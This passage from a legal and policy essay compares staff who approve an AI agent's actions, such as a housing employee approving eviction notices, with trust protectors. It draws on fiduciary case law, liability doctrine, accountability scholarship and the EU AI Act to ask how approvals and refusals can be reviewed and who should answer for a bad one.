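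It could instead use software to choose which 40 need a person. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) offers some support for this from computer security. Analysts in the trial reviewed emails that users had reported as possible fraud. When a Microsoft agent ordered the queue and explained its verdicts, the analysts found up to 6.5 times as many genuine cases per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77 per cent. Both the ordering and the explanations contributed to the gain in efficiency. However, Microsoft sells the agent, and fraudulent emails may be easier to recognise than unfair evictions.

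Sorting would also make harmful notices more common among those the employee reads. If it placed 45 of the year's 50 harmful notices among the 10,000 that the employee reads, about one in 220 of those would be harmful, rather than one in 1,000. The other five would be among the 40,000 that nobody reads, so the association would have to decide how to handle those 40,000. It could let the agent send a reminder or offer a repayment plan in these cases, and hold back any eviction notice until somebody has time to read the file.

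## How an approval or a refusal can be reviewed

Even an employee who has ten minutes to review each notice will sometimes approve one that should not be sent, and the tenant who receives it will want the decision reviewed. Trust courts have long reviewed decisions that the law leaves to trustees. They mostly examine how the trustee decided, and less often interfere with the result.

### What a court asks

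A judge who reviews a fiduciary's decision asks five questions:

1. Did the fiduciary have the power to do this?
2. Did they act honestly?
3. Did they use the power for its proper purpose?
4. Did they consider what was relevant and ignore what was not?
5. Could a reasonable person in their position have reached this decision?

The association has no power to send a notice to a tenant who owes nothing, even if the employee read the file carefully. An employee who approves a well-founded notice to get back at the tenant has used the power for the wrong purpose, and one who misses a letter from the benefits office has failed to consider something relevant. The judge will rarely reject a decision for unreasonableness alone, because sensible people disagree about many evictions and the judge rules out only decisions that no sensible person would make.

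A judge who would have given the tenant another month therefore can't overturn the notice on that ground. Lord Truro said in 1851 that the court supervises the "honesty, integrity, and fairness" of trustees' deliberations but not, as a rule, the accuracy of their conclusions. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court thought it quite unrealistic to expect infallible judgement from trustees, after counsel argued that trustees who must consider relevant matters must also reach the right answer.

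Judges hesitate to overrule trustees partly because the settlor gave the decision to the trustee. Trustees also usually know the family better than a judge can after a few days in court, and beneficiaries could not safely spend a payment if anyone might persuade a judge to change it. These reasons apply unevenly to people who approve an AI agent's actions. An employee who has met the tenant may deserve the same respect, but one who has seen only the agent's summary knows no more than the person reviewing the case. The employee was also chosen by the association, not by the tenant or anyone acting for the tenant.

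The 2026 ruling allows protectors to judge a plan's merits and refuse it as unwise, but a judge reviewing that refusal still considers only whether the protector decided properly, not whether the plan was wise.

When someone holds a personal power, a court reviews only whether they had the power to make the decision, acted honestly and used the power for its proper purpose. A careless or eccentric decision can therefore stand. Within a trust, the court may still have a reserve power to intervene. As Briggs and Richards recount, Evans drew on textbooks which held that a court can intervene in a protector's refusal in order to keep the trust running properly, even if the protector owes no fiduciary duty. An approval step at a housing association is not part of a trust, so nobody could rely on that reserve power there.

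### How a decision reaches a judge

English lawyers sort these cases into four categories named after *Public Trustee v Cooper*. According to Binnington's *From Bishops to Blessings* (2019), the judge Robert Walker drew up the categories in an unreported 1995 trustee case, *Re Egerton Trust Retirement Benefit Scheme*, and another judge adopted them in *Cooper* in 1999. Walker warned that there were probably many variations.

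| What the judge has to settle | What the judge does | Nearest equivalent at the association |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the trustees have the power at all | Interprets the deed or the statute | The employee asks a lawyer whether the arrears justify a notice |
| Whether a momentous decision the trustees have made is a proper one | Blesses it or declines to | The employee asks a manager to check the eviction of a large family |
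| What to do when the trustees have a conflict or cannot agree, and hand over their discretion | Makes the decision | The employee passes on a cousin's file |
| Whether the trustees acted wrongly in something they have already done | Rules on the complaint | The tenant complains about a notice |

Trustees normally start the first three kinds of case before they act. A beneficiary usually complains to the court afterwards, when mistakes are harder to put right. An association that wants review to prevent harm should therefore make it easy for its staff to ask for a second opinion.

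The quality of that opinion depends on what the staff send. Binnington quotes English judges who insist that a court asked to bless a decision is "not a rubber stamp" and needs all the relevant facts and documents. In Jersey, the trustee must also set out the arguments for and against the plan. A manager who sees only the agent's summary and draft notice gets the same one-sided picture as the employee, so the employee should add the strongest argument for leaving the tenant alone.

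### When a careless decision fails

*Pitt v Holt* concerns decisions that were within a trustee's power, honest and for a proper purpose, but badly thought through. Before 2013, English courts would set such a decision aside if the trustees had overlooked something relevant and would, or might, otherwise have decided differently. The courts did not require anyone to be at fault. Trustees used this rule to undo transactions that turned out to produce large tax bills.

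The Supreme Court added the requirement of a breach of duty. One of the two appeals involved the Futter family's trusts, whose trustees made decisions in early 2008 with capital gains tax as probably their most important consideration. They thought about the tax a great deal and took advice, but the advice was wrong because their solicitors had overlooked a change in the law. Trustees who conscientiously follow apparently competent professional advice on a matter within their powers do not breach their duty, so the mistake was not a ground for undoing the Futter trustees' decisions.

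A trustee's decision made in breach of duty is voidable, but only at the request of someone it harmed, and the court may refuse to set it aside or may attach conditions. Under the Privy Council's *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)* (2025), a judge first decides whether the trustee's thinking was poor enough to be a breach, and only then considers what difference the breach made.

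Collas Crill's *Challenges to (in)adequate deliberation after Dawson-Damer* (2025) describes a dispute over US$402 million. In 2006 and 2009 a trustee moved 98 per cent of a fund into new trusts that excluded one of the beneficiaries, Ashley Dawson-Damer, without up-to-date information about her finances. The Bahamian courts found no breach of duty, partly because they thought the information would have changed nothing. The Privy Council held that they had merged two questions, whether the trustee had breached its duty and whether the breach affected the decision. It found a breach but let the transfers stand, because Dawson-Damer could not show that proper deliberation might have led to a different result, let alone that it would have. She was already very wealthy, the settlor had wanted the money to go mainly to the next generation, and the trustee had kept back 2 per cent for her, now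 worth about US$14 million.

Collas Crill considers these principles relevant to protectors as well as trustees. The protection for people who rely on advice is the hardest part to apply to someone who approves an AI agent's actions. Suppose the benefits office accepts a claim, but the agent misreads the letter and tells the employee that the claim was rejected. An employee who had no reason to doubt the summary is in much the same position as the Futter trustees. But the employee could open the letter, whereas the trustees had hired solicitors because they could not answer the tax question themselves. The Supreme Court also repeated that advisers advise and trustees decide. An employee can fairly rely on the agent for sums that the association has tested, but much less for the content of a letter that decides the case.

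Sometimes nobody will be at fault, and under the English rule the notice would then stand, even though no one made an informed decision about it. Mondaq's *Dawson-Damer* notes that Jersey's legislation lets a court strike down a badly considered decision without finding a breach of duty. The Jersey rule would suit approvals of AI actions better. The English rule protects the certainty of transactions that other people may have relied on for years, but nobody has relied on an eviction notice sent last week, and reopening it need not mean blaming the employee.

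### Why a refusal is harder to put right

A reviewer can stop an action by setting aside its approval, but setting aside a refusal does not authorize the action. Binnington describes a Jersey case, *In re Y Trust* (2014), in which trustees asked the court to bless their refusal to give information to a former beneficiary. The court did so, but observed that the refusal would ordinarily have stood even if it had withheld its blessing.

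If a trust's protector blocks a trustee's proposal, the trustee or a beneficiary can complain. A beneficiary who hoped to receive money under the proposal usually has no right to it, but can insist that a fiduciary protector consider the proposal properly. The complaint therefore tends to lead to a new decision, which may be another refusal.

An AI agent has no interests of its own to defend and no standing in any court, so nobody may complain about a wrongful refusal. Suppose a housing association's agent finds that the association overcharged a tenant and proposes cancelling £300 of arrears. An employee refuses because cancellations require a long form. A wrongful approval would at least reach the person it harmed, but this tenant never learns of the proposal, which is recorded only in the association's log. If the association audits only approvals, it will miss such cases.

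### Breaking a deadlock

When a trustee and a protector reasonably disagree, neither has done anything that a court would normally correct. In *Piedmont*, Birt left open whether a court could step in if complete deadlock was doing real damage to the beneficiaries. He mentioned the Royal Court of Jersey's *Garnham v PC and Others* (2012), over which he had presided, as authority that a court can decide when trustees who must act unanimously cannot agree. But a protector's refusal is different, because those trustees share one decision that the settlor wanted them to make, while a protector who refuses consent is doing what the settlor appointed them to do.

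The UK Supreme Court's *Lehtimäki and others (Respondents) v Cooper (Appellant)* (2020) is the leading case on ordering someone to give consent. Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper, then married, founded the Children's Investment Fund Foundation in 2002 to help children in developing countries. The running of the charity broke down along with their marriage. They agreed that Cooper would leave and that the foundation would give US$360 million to a new charity of hers. Company law required the foundation's members to approve the grant. Hohn and Cooper were two of the three members but had a conflict of interest, so the vote fell to the third, Marko Lehtimäki.

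The trustees handed their own decision about the grant to the High Court. The judge found the question difficult and accepted that a reasonable fiduciary could oppose the grant, but concluded that the grant was in the charity's best interests. He ordered Lehtimäki to vote for it. The Court of Appeal cancelled that order because Lehtimäki had said he would do what he honestly thought best for the charity, so he had not threatened to breach his duty.

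The UK Supreme Court restored the order, though its members gave different reasons. Briggs, supported by two others, held that a fiduciary may follow his own judgement only while the question is open. Once a court has heard him and decided what is best for the charity, voting the other way would breach his duty, and if he cannot in good conscience comply, he should resign. Arden thought this too hard on someone acting in good faith. She reached the same result by treating the threatened impasse as a rare exception to the rule that courts do not interfere with honest fiduciaries. Reed agreed with some reluctance and thought the facts unlikely to recur.

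Briggs limited how far trustees can use the case to get around a veto by handing their decision to a judge, winning on the merits and having the protector ordered to consent. If the foundation's trustees had decided on the grant without going to court, he wrote, Lehtimäki could properly have considered the matter afresh and blocked it. The case also concerned a charity, and charities receive special treatment from the courts. In 2026 Briggs and Richards described deadlock as something a settlor deliberately builds in, which would make little sense if trustees could escape it whenever they liked. In the dispute that Stewarts describe, the Jersey court declined to order consent, and the most the trustee obtained was an indication that the protector would carefully consider any comments the judges made.

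A manager at the housing association can break a deadlock in an afternoon, because the association gave the employee the veto. The manager should still decide what is right for the case, as the High Court judge did. Finding that the agent's proposal was reasonable is not enough to prefer it, because the employee's refusal may have been just as reasonable.

### Removing the person

A court can also remove a protector. The test is the welfare of the beneficiaries, so they need not prove misconduct. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884) the Privy Council removed trustees because the trust could not work properly while they stayed, even though nobody had yet established their alleged wrongdoing. Hostility alone is not enough, because any beneficiary could then remove a firm protector by picking a quarrel. The Jersey protector who enforced the settlors' wishes lost his office because the bad relations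 were harming the trusts. A clause that excuses honest mistakes does not prevent a protector's removal, since *Pitt v Holt* confirms that it may save a trustee from paying compensation but does not keep the trustee in office.

Removing an employee from the queue affects only future decisions. If the association removes someone for approving notices without reading them, the tenants who received those notices last month still have them, so the association should also have somebody recheck the employee's recent approvals. Those tenants could hardly have asked for the removal, since each saw only one decision and the problem was visible only across hundreds.

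### Whether the decision-maker must give reasons

Beneficiaries who want to challenge a decision often don't know why the trustees made it. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), a daughter of the settlor was unhappy with what the trustees proposed to give her and asked for the minutes and papers of their meetings. The Court of Appeal held that trustees don't have to hand over documents that reveal the reasons for their discretionary decisions. It thought disclosure would cause family quarrels and might make the trustees' job impossible.

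If trustees do give reasons, a court can examine them, which gives cautious trustees an incentive not to give any. The rule has become slightly less strict. Binnington explains that when a beneficiary asks for a letter of wishes, trustees must use their discretion to decide whether to release it, though an English court will not ordinarily interfere if they refuse. Jersey's courts have left open whether they might decide such questions themselves.

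Data protection law can also give a person access to the same papers. Before her case reached the Privy Council, Dawson-Damer had asked the trustee's London solicitors for the personal data they held about her. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that the trustee's right under trust law to keep documents from a beneficiary did not exempt those documents from such a request, and that it did not matter if she wanted the data for litigation. A tenant could similarly ask the association for its records about her, which might include the agent's summary and any note the employee wrote.

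The arguments for secrecy are weak for people who approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. A housing employee is not part of the tenant's family, and is paid for the work rather than doing a favour. Some information needs protection, such as the name of a neighbour who complained, but the association can remove the name and still tell the tenant which facts the employee relied on. Unless she knows those facts, she cannot point out that one is wrong, which is the objection most likely to succeed.

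### What an affected person can use today

A tenant in England has protections that do not depend on a person reviewing the eviction notice an AI agent proposes. The landlord needs a court order to evict her, and for some grounds the judge must also find eviction reasonable. The judge makes a fresh decision and has no stake in the rent, but looks at the arrears and the tenancy and may never learn that an AI agent proposed the notice. Tenants who leave as soon as the notice arrives never get a hearing.

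If the landlord is a public body or carries out a public function, the tenant may be able to seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether an authority acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. In *R (Weaver) v London & Quadrant Housing Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held by a majority that a housing association was carrying out a public function when it ended a social tenancy. The grounds closely resemble those on which courts review fiduciaries' decisions, and judges are just as unwilling to make the decision themselves. Claimants must apply promptly, and within three months.

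Under Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement, a tenant can demand human intervention and contest the result if an employee approved her notice without reading it, but not if the employee read the file and misjudged it. To find out which happened, she needs records that the association holds.

People in the European Union can also ask how an automated system reached its decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had actually used her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough.

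Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human made. If a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk systems, a person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment agents as high-risk, along with finance agents that assess creditworthiness. An agent that proposes evictions for a private landlord is not obviously on the Act's list of high-risk systems, but one that helps a public authority withdraw housing assistance may be.

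The right to an explanation under Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's main duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Because the right covers only systems that count as high-risk, a deployer may well argue that nobody can use it before then. Even once it clearly applies, it will not entitle people to a new decision. It does not cover England.

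For many people, the most useful remedy is probably an internal appeal. A senior colleague can look at the merits, take new information by phone and reverse the decision the same day. The colleague has no reason to defer to the first decision-maker as a judge would, because the association can give the decision to anyone it likes. But an appeal is of little use if the colleague reads the same summary or has the same bonus that depends on the arrears figure.

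### Where review fails

The tenant's letter may not tell her that an agent proposed the notice or that a person approved it, so she may not know there is an approval to question. One sentence in the letter would fix this if it said that software drafted the notice, that a member of staff approved it, what the main reasons were and how to ask for another look.

Others affected by a decision have no obvious legal way to challenge it because it was not about them. For example, if the employee wrongly refuses to end a tenancy, the family at the top of the waiting list loses a home it might have had. A court overseeing a trust can appoint someone to represent children and unborn beneficiaries. A housing association could similarly have a reviewer check a sample of decisions for their effect on people on the waiting list.

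Some actions cannot be undone. A programmer who approves a bad change to a project can usually restore the earlier version, but cannot take back a file of customers' details that the agent has sent to a stranger's server. An association can withdraw an eviction notice, but once another family has moved into the flat, a successful appeal may bring little more than an apology. Serious actions therefore warrant a delay between the approval and the act. If the association held eviction notices for three days and telephoned the tenant in the meantime, it would catch many mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

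As the deployer, the association also holds the only records of whether the employee opened the file, how long it stayed open and what the agent's summary contained, and it may delete them before a complaint arrives. It should keep them for at least as long as somebody could challenge the action. If the tenant shows that nobody opened her file, the association should have to prove that the notice would have gone out anyway. English law already puts a similar burden on fiduciaries who misappropriate property, because they are better placed to know what caused the loss.

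### One notice, reviewed twice

In the earlier example, a tenant owes ten weeks' rent because the benefits office stopped her payments by mistake. The office's letter promising to pay is in the file, but the agent's summary leaves it out, and the employee approves the notice after forty seconds without opening the file. Suppose a court reviewed this approval under trust law, which no court has yet done for a person who approves an AI agent's actions.

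If the veto is a fiduciary power, the tenant would have a weak case against the association's power, since ten weeks of arrears are enough, and nothing suggests dishonesty or a bad motive. Her complaint is that the employee overlooked the letter. This is probably a breach, because the letter was one click away, though the association might reply that the employee relied on the agent as trustees rely on a solicitor. She cannot prove that the breach changed the outcome, but an employee who read the letter might well have waited, which is more than Dawson-Damer could show. The court could set the approval aside, perhaps on condition that she pays the arrears when the benefit arrives. Somebody at the association would then decide again after reading the letter, and could still lawfully approve the notice.

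If the veto is a personal power, the approval stands because the employee stayed within its terms and was honest. The result might change if the screen had made the employee tick a box marked "I have read the file". Ticking it would have been a lie, and courts do examine honesty. An association that adds such a box therefore gives the tenant a new ground of complaint.

Other faults in the same notice would lead to these results:

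| What went wrong | Fiduciary power | Personal power |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant owes nothing | The notice fails | The notice fails |
| The employee wanted revenge | The approval fails | The approval fails |
| The employee read everything and made a choice no reasonable person would make | A court may set the approval aside | The approval stands, unless the choice is so strange that it points to bad faith |
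| The employee read everything and made a choice the judge dislikes | The approval stands | The approval stands |

Suppose the agent did notice the letter and proposed a repayment plan, but the employee refused it because they refuse every plan. A personal power would allow this. Under a fiduciary power, the employee has failed to consider the case, so a court could set the refusal aside, but the tenant would still have no plan until somebody approved one.

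Trust law also gives consent more force than housing law does. The Bermudian deeds forbade the trustees to pay out capital without consent, so a payment without valid consent was outside their power. The association's approval step is an internal arrangement, so a notice that meets all the legal requirements is probably valid even if the approval behind it was worthless, unless the tenancy agreement makes a person's approval a condition. Without that condition, or a right under public or data protection law, the review would not help the tenant much.

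### Whether review makes approvers defensive

An employee who expects a judge or an appeals panel to examine every decision may protect themselves by refusing anything doubtful or writing long notes for the file. Good people might also avoid the job. Arden worried similarly in the charity case that exposing honest members to findings of breach would discourage people from helping to run charities.

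Briggs replied that nobody was proposing to punish Lehtimäki, and that a court's help with very hard decisions ought to encourage people who hesitate to take on such a role. The general law supports him. A fiduciary who was honest, knew the relevant facts and stayed within the range of reasonable decisions has little to fear, even if the result was bad. The easiest way for an approver to survive review is therefore to do what the tenant wants, which is to read the file and write down what mattered in it.

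That reassurance holds only if the approver had time to read the file. With 200 notices a day, the employee could not meet the standard for every one, and would have good reason to worry about a reviewer who spends a morning on a decision that took two minutes. The reviewer should therefore ask what a careful person could have found out in the time available. If that is very little, the approval may still need to be reversed, but the reviewer should attribute the bad decision to the two-minute limit, which the association set.

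Review can also push approvers toward one decision. If tenants can challenge notices but nobody ever questions a refusal, the safest course for an approver is to refuse, and families on the waiting list wait longer for a home. Requiring a written reason only for refusals has the opposite effect, because approving becomes safer. An association can avoid both problems by asking for a short reason either way and rechecking refusals as often as approvals.

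## Whether the individual or the organisation should answer for a bad approval

Withdrawing a wrongful notice after a review does not repay the money a tenant has already lost because of it. Suppose the agent confuses two rent accounts and proposes to evict a tenant who owes nothing, and the housing employee approves the notice after two minutes. The tenant does not know she could contest it, so she moves out and spends £4,000 on removals and temporary housing before the association discovers the mistake. She bears that loss unless the employee, the association or the company that supplied the agent has to compensate her.

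### Loyal but careless

The employee favoured nobody and gained nothing, so the tenant has little reason to complain of disloyalty. English law treats carelessness as a separate wrong. In *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society* (1996), a solicitor who acted for both the buyers of a house and their lender failed to tell the lender about a second mortgage. He had been negligent, but Lord Justice Millett held on appeal that he had not breached his fiduciary duty, because a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" for his master is not unfaithful.

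The two wrongs also have different remedies. A fiduciary who breaks the rule against conflicts of interest may have to give up a profit even if nobody lost anything. A careless person owes compensation only for loss the carelessness caused. If the employee is a fiduciary who never thought about the notice, a court might set the approval aside, but that would not give the tenant her £4,000. To recover it, she would normally need to show that somebody owed her a duty of care.

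The care a veto holder owes depends partly on whether they are paid. Briggs and Richards expected paid professionals to owe a duty of care, "subject to any immunities", and did not discuss unpaid protectors. The nearest guide in English law is the Trustee Act 2000, which requires trustees to take reasonable care in the circumstances. The standard rises if a trustee has special knowledge, and again if the trustee acts as a professional. The Act does not cover protectors, but by the same standard an aunt who holds a veto as a favour to the family would not have to read a company's accounts the way a trust company would.

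The housing employee is closer to the trust company because approving notices is their paid job. If they used to practise housing law, a court applying this scale would expect them to spot defects that a colleague might miss.

### Exoneration and indemnity

A trust deed can shield a protector from paying for mistakes in two ways. An exoneration clause excuses the protector from liability for some kinds of breach, so the beneficiaries bear the loss. An indemnity leaves the protector liable but lets them recover the money from another source, usually the trust fund.

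English law lets a trust deed excuse trustees even from gross negligence, as the Court of Appeal held in 1997 in *Armitage v Nurse and Others*. The exoneration clause in that case left the trustees liable only for loss caused by their "own actual fraud". The judge who first heard the case had said that courts read such clauses strictly against the trustees who rely on them, so a trustee cannot count on vague wording. Jersey's trust statute keeps trustees liable for gross negligence whatever the deed provides.

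Even the widest clause only prevents the beneficiaries from making a careless protector pay compensation. The protector must still be honest, and a court can still override the decision or remove the protector.

Under Missouri Revised Statutes' *Section 456.8-808* (2013), a protector who could veto a trustee's investments or distributions had the same duties and liabilities as a trustee when using that power. The legislature amended the section in 2018, and Missouri Revised Statutes' *Section 456.8-808* (2021) adds the exception "unless the trust instrument expressly provides otherwise". Both versions protect the trustee from liability for loss that results when a protector withholds consent, though the earlier one did not protect a trustee who acted in bad faith or with reckless indifference. A trust deed that uses the new exception can therefore leave a beneficiary with nobody to sue over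 a careless refusal. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Section 15-16-808* is stricter, because it lets a deed reduce the liability of someone who directs a trust only as far as it could reduce a trustee's.

Missouri also makes the trust fund pay a protector's reasonable legal costs, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of bad faith or reckless indifference. A beneficiary who sues may therefore pay both sides' legal costs. This seems hard on the beneficiary, but without it few people would accept an unpaid role that exposed them to years of litigation.

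Most of the Bermudian deeds lacked such protection, and Kawaley had inferred from this that the protectors' role was modest. Counsel for the A branch had dropped the point by the final appeal, and Briggs and Richards agreed that it did not help. By the same reasoning, if an association has never promised to cover its staff's mistakes, that does not mean little is expected of them.

An association can easily give its employee an indemnity, since this is only a promise to pay the employee's liabilities. Exoneration is much harder to copy. A trust deed can limit what beneficiaries may claim because their rights come from the deed, but the tenant's rights do not come from the employee's contract, so a clause in that contract cannot take them away. The association would have to put the clause in the tenancy agreement, where a court might strike it out as unfair to a consumer.

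### The protector who did nothing

*Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust* is one of the few cases in which beneficiaries have tried to hold a protector liable for failing to act. A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. His first lawyer, Patrick Davis, referred him to J. Michael Ponder, who won a large settlement. The money went into a trust for McLean's needs, with Ponder as protector. Ponder could remove and replace trustees but had no veto over what they spent. In May 1999 he appointed Davis as one of the new trustees. Davis and the other new trustee had sent Ponder clients over the years, and Ponder had shared some of the fees from those clients with Davis.

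*Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust vs. J. Michael Ponder* (2013), the final judgment, reports the trust's lawyers' claim that the fund fell from more than $1 million in August 1999 to about $180,000 in 2002. They complained of $147,808 spent on electronics and of a $50,000 fence that they said should have cost no more than $18,000. They also alleged that McLean and his lawyer warned Ponder about the spending in the summer of 2000 and that Ponder did nothing.

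The trust sued in 2004. The trial court dismissed the claim against Ponder, but the Missouri Court of Appeals revived it in 2009, in the state's first reported decision on a protector's duties. Under the deed, Ponder held his powers "in a fiduciary capacity" but was not liable for any action taken in good faith. When the case went back for trial, the judge ruled that Ponder had no duty to monitor the trustees but could not ignore conduct that threatened the trust's purposes. Once he knew of such conduct, he might have had a duty to remove a trustee.

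The trust still lost. After three days of evidence, the judge took the case away from the jury because nobody had shown what Ponder's inaction had cost. The trust's own expert thought that Ponder should have replaced the trustees in December 1999, so the trust could not count anything they had spent before then as a loss he caused. That excluded more than two thirds of the money for electronics. Nobody identified a later purchase that new trustees would have avoided. The judge agreed with the trust's lawyer that "this is a disaster", but he could deal only with the evidence that the jury had heard. The Court of Appeals upheld his decision in October 2013, nine years after the trust first sued. It did not decide whether Ponder had breached his duty or whether the good-faith clause covered a failure to act.

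The trial judge's distinction between monitoring and ignoring is useful for approvers. The housing employee doesn't need to investigate how the agent matches payments to accounts. But if a colleague mentions that the agent has confused two tenants with the same surname, the employee can't ignore the warning and keep approving notices.

The tenant in the example would find it easier to prove her loss than McLean's trust did. Her notice went out because the employee approved it, and a glance at the rent account would have revealed the mistake. If the mistake were less obvious, she would face the same difficulty as the trust, because she would have to show that a careful approver would have refused. Either way, she would need the money and patience for a lawsuit over £4,000 against somebody whose name she may not know.

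### Blaming the nearest person

The best-known argument against putting the burden on individual operators comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

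One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots' response stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but they had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude because the automation normally did it. She objects to accounts that stop at the pilots and leave out how the system made those mistakes more likely.

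In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who should have been watching the road, was streaming a television programme. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, so not every operator in a crumple zone is innocent. But punishing the driver did nothing to correct the failings that investigators had found at Uber.

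The housing employee could easily end up in this position. Their name is on the approval, so an association that wants to calm an angry tenant can truthfully say that a member of staff made a mistake. It may even dismiss the employee and give their replacement the same 200 notices a day.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price trace part of the problem to confusion about why a person is included in an automated process. The person might be there to correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, slow decisions down, show respect for the people affected, or take responsibility when something goes wrong. Lawmakers often require a human without specifying which of these roles they want, although a person suited to one may be useless in another. For example, someone who lacks the knowledge or time to catch errors can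 still be made to take responsibility for them.

If an association never defines the employee's role, it can decide what that role was after something goes wrong. For example, it might add the approval step so that it can tell tenants a human was involved, then blame the employee for missing an error that nobody had equipped them to find. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, because adding a human to a poor process may make it worse.

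In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms because officials can point to the human safeguard. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and publish both for democratic review.

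Anthropic's finding that approvers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven is evidence of the first fault Green identifies, at least for coding. His remedy would also be practical for the housing association. Before sending any real notices, it could mix known errors into a trial queue, count how many its staff caught at 200 notices a day, and publish the result. If they caught 14 per cent, the association could hardly describe the approval step as protection for tenants.

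None of this proves that approvers should have no duties. An approver who knows they will never have to answer for an approval has less reason to read the file, and sometimes only the approver could have noticed the mistake. Elish's argument is strongest against making the approver answer alone.

### Giving an account without taking the blame

Recent work on AI agents starts from the opposite worry, that nobody will answer at all. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that responsibility disappears when many people contribute to an agent's behaviour, the agent acts faster than anyone can intervene, and the law has no rule for the result. The paper objects to companies that explain a failure by calling the system autonomous, since people chose its permissions and decided to deploy it. It also warns that the workers whose hidden labour keeps "autonomous" systems reliable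 may be the ones exposed to liability.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy, which allows people to be held responsible before anyone has proved they were at fault. An answerable person owes an explanation to those affected. Blame is appropriate only if the person can offer neither a justification, which shows that they did nothing wrong, nor a good excuse for doing wrong.

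Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence. The agent declines low-priority meetings, and over a week its refusals cut a student off from supervision. The head did not see the individual messages and may never have foreseen the pattern. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the student an answer, because supervising students is part of her role and she wrote the agent's instructions.

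The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to avoid what they can't foresee. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The head of the group could not have stopped that message, but she could have taken precautions against neglecting her students. This second opportunity makes her answerable, even if her precautions were faultless.

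If responsibility follows the opportunity to take precautions, the housing association bears most of it. It chose the agent, set the length of the queue and decided what appears on the screen. The employee could open the file, refuse the notice or complain about the workload, but could not change those conditions. Baum and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They limit their account to a single person who sets an agent's instructions, and warn that it needs further work before it can cover institutions or several decision-makers.

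They also reject the idea that holding one party more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. The association and the company that supplied the agent can each owe the tenant a full explanation, and the employee can owe one for their own part. This removes one attraction of a crumple zone, because the association gains nothing by pointing out that the employee has already explained.

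An explanation would help the tenant somewhat, because she would learn that the agent had confused two accounts and could warn her neighbours to check theirs. But it would not pay for her move, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question. So a theory of who must answer can be right even if the tenant still bears the loss.

### Where the law now puts the burden

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and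 to give them the support they need.

Neither article gives the overseer a duty towards the people affected. Under the Act, the deployer must appoint the overseer and the provider must equip them. Approving notices for an association does not make an employee a deployer, because the employee works under the association's authority. A regulator can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26, but the money goes to the state, not the tenant.

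Article 26 also requires "support" for overseers but sets no minimum time for a decision, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A deployer could appoint a well-trained person with full authority to refuse and give them 200 cases a day. A regulator might find that this breaks the rule on support, but the Act does not settle the question. Gaube and colleagues are more specific. They say an organisation has to plan, among other things, how much time is available for reviewing output, who does the checking, and how overseers reach more senior colleagues. In their hospital example, one radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in how the system performs over time.

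These duties are not yet in force. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, many approvers will fall outside them. Nannini and colleagues place coding agents under the Act's transparency rules rather than its high-risk rules, so Articles 14 and 26 would not ordinarily protect the programmer or the people who rely on the programmer's code. They add that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

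Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing detailed instructions for an agent could count as such a modification. If it does, an organisation that rewrites its agent's instructions to suit its own cases could become responsible for the design of its approval screen as well as for the staff who use it.

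The EU has done less about compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but later withdrew it. A revised directive on defective products covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a tenant's removal costs.

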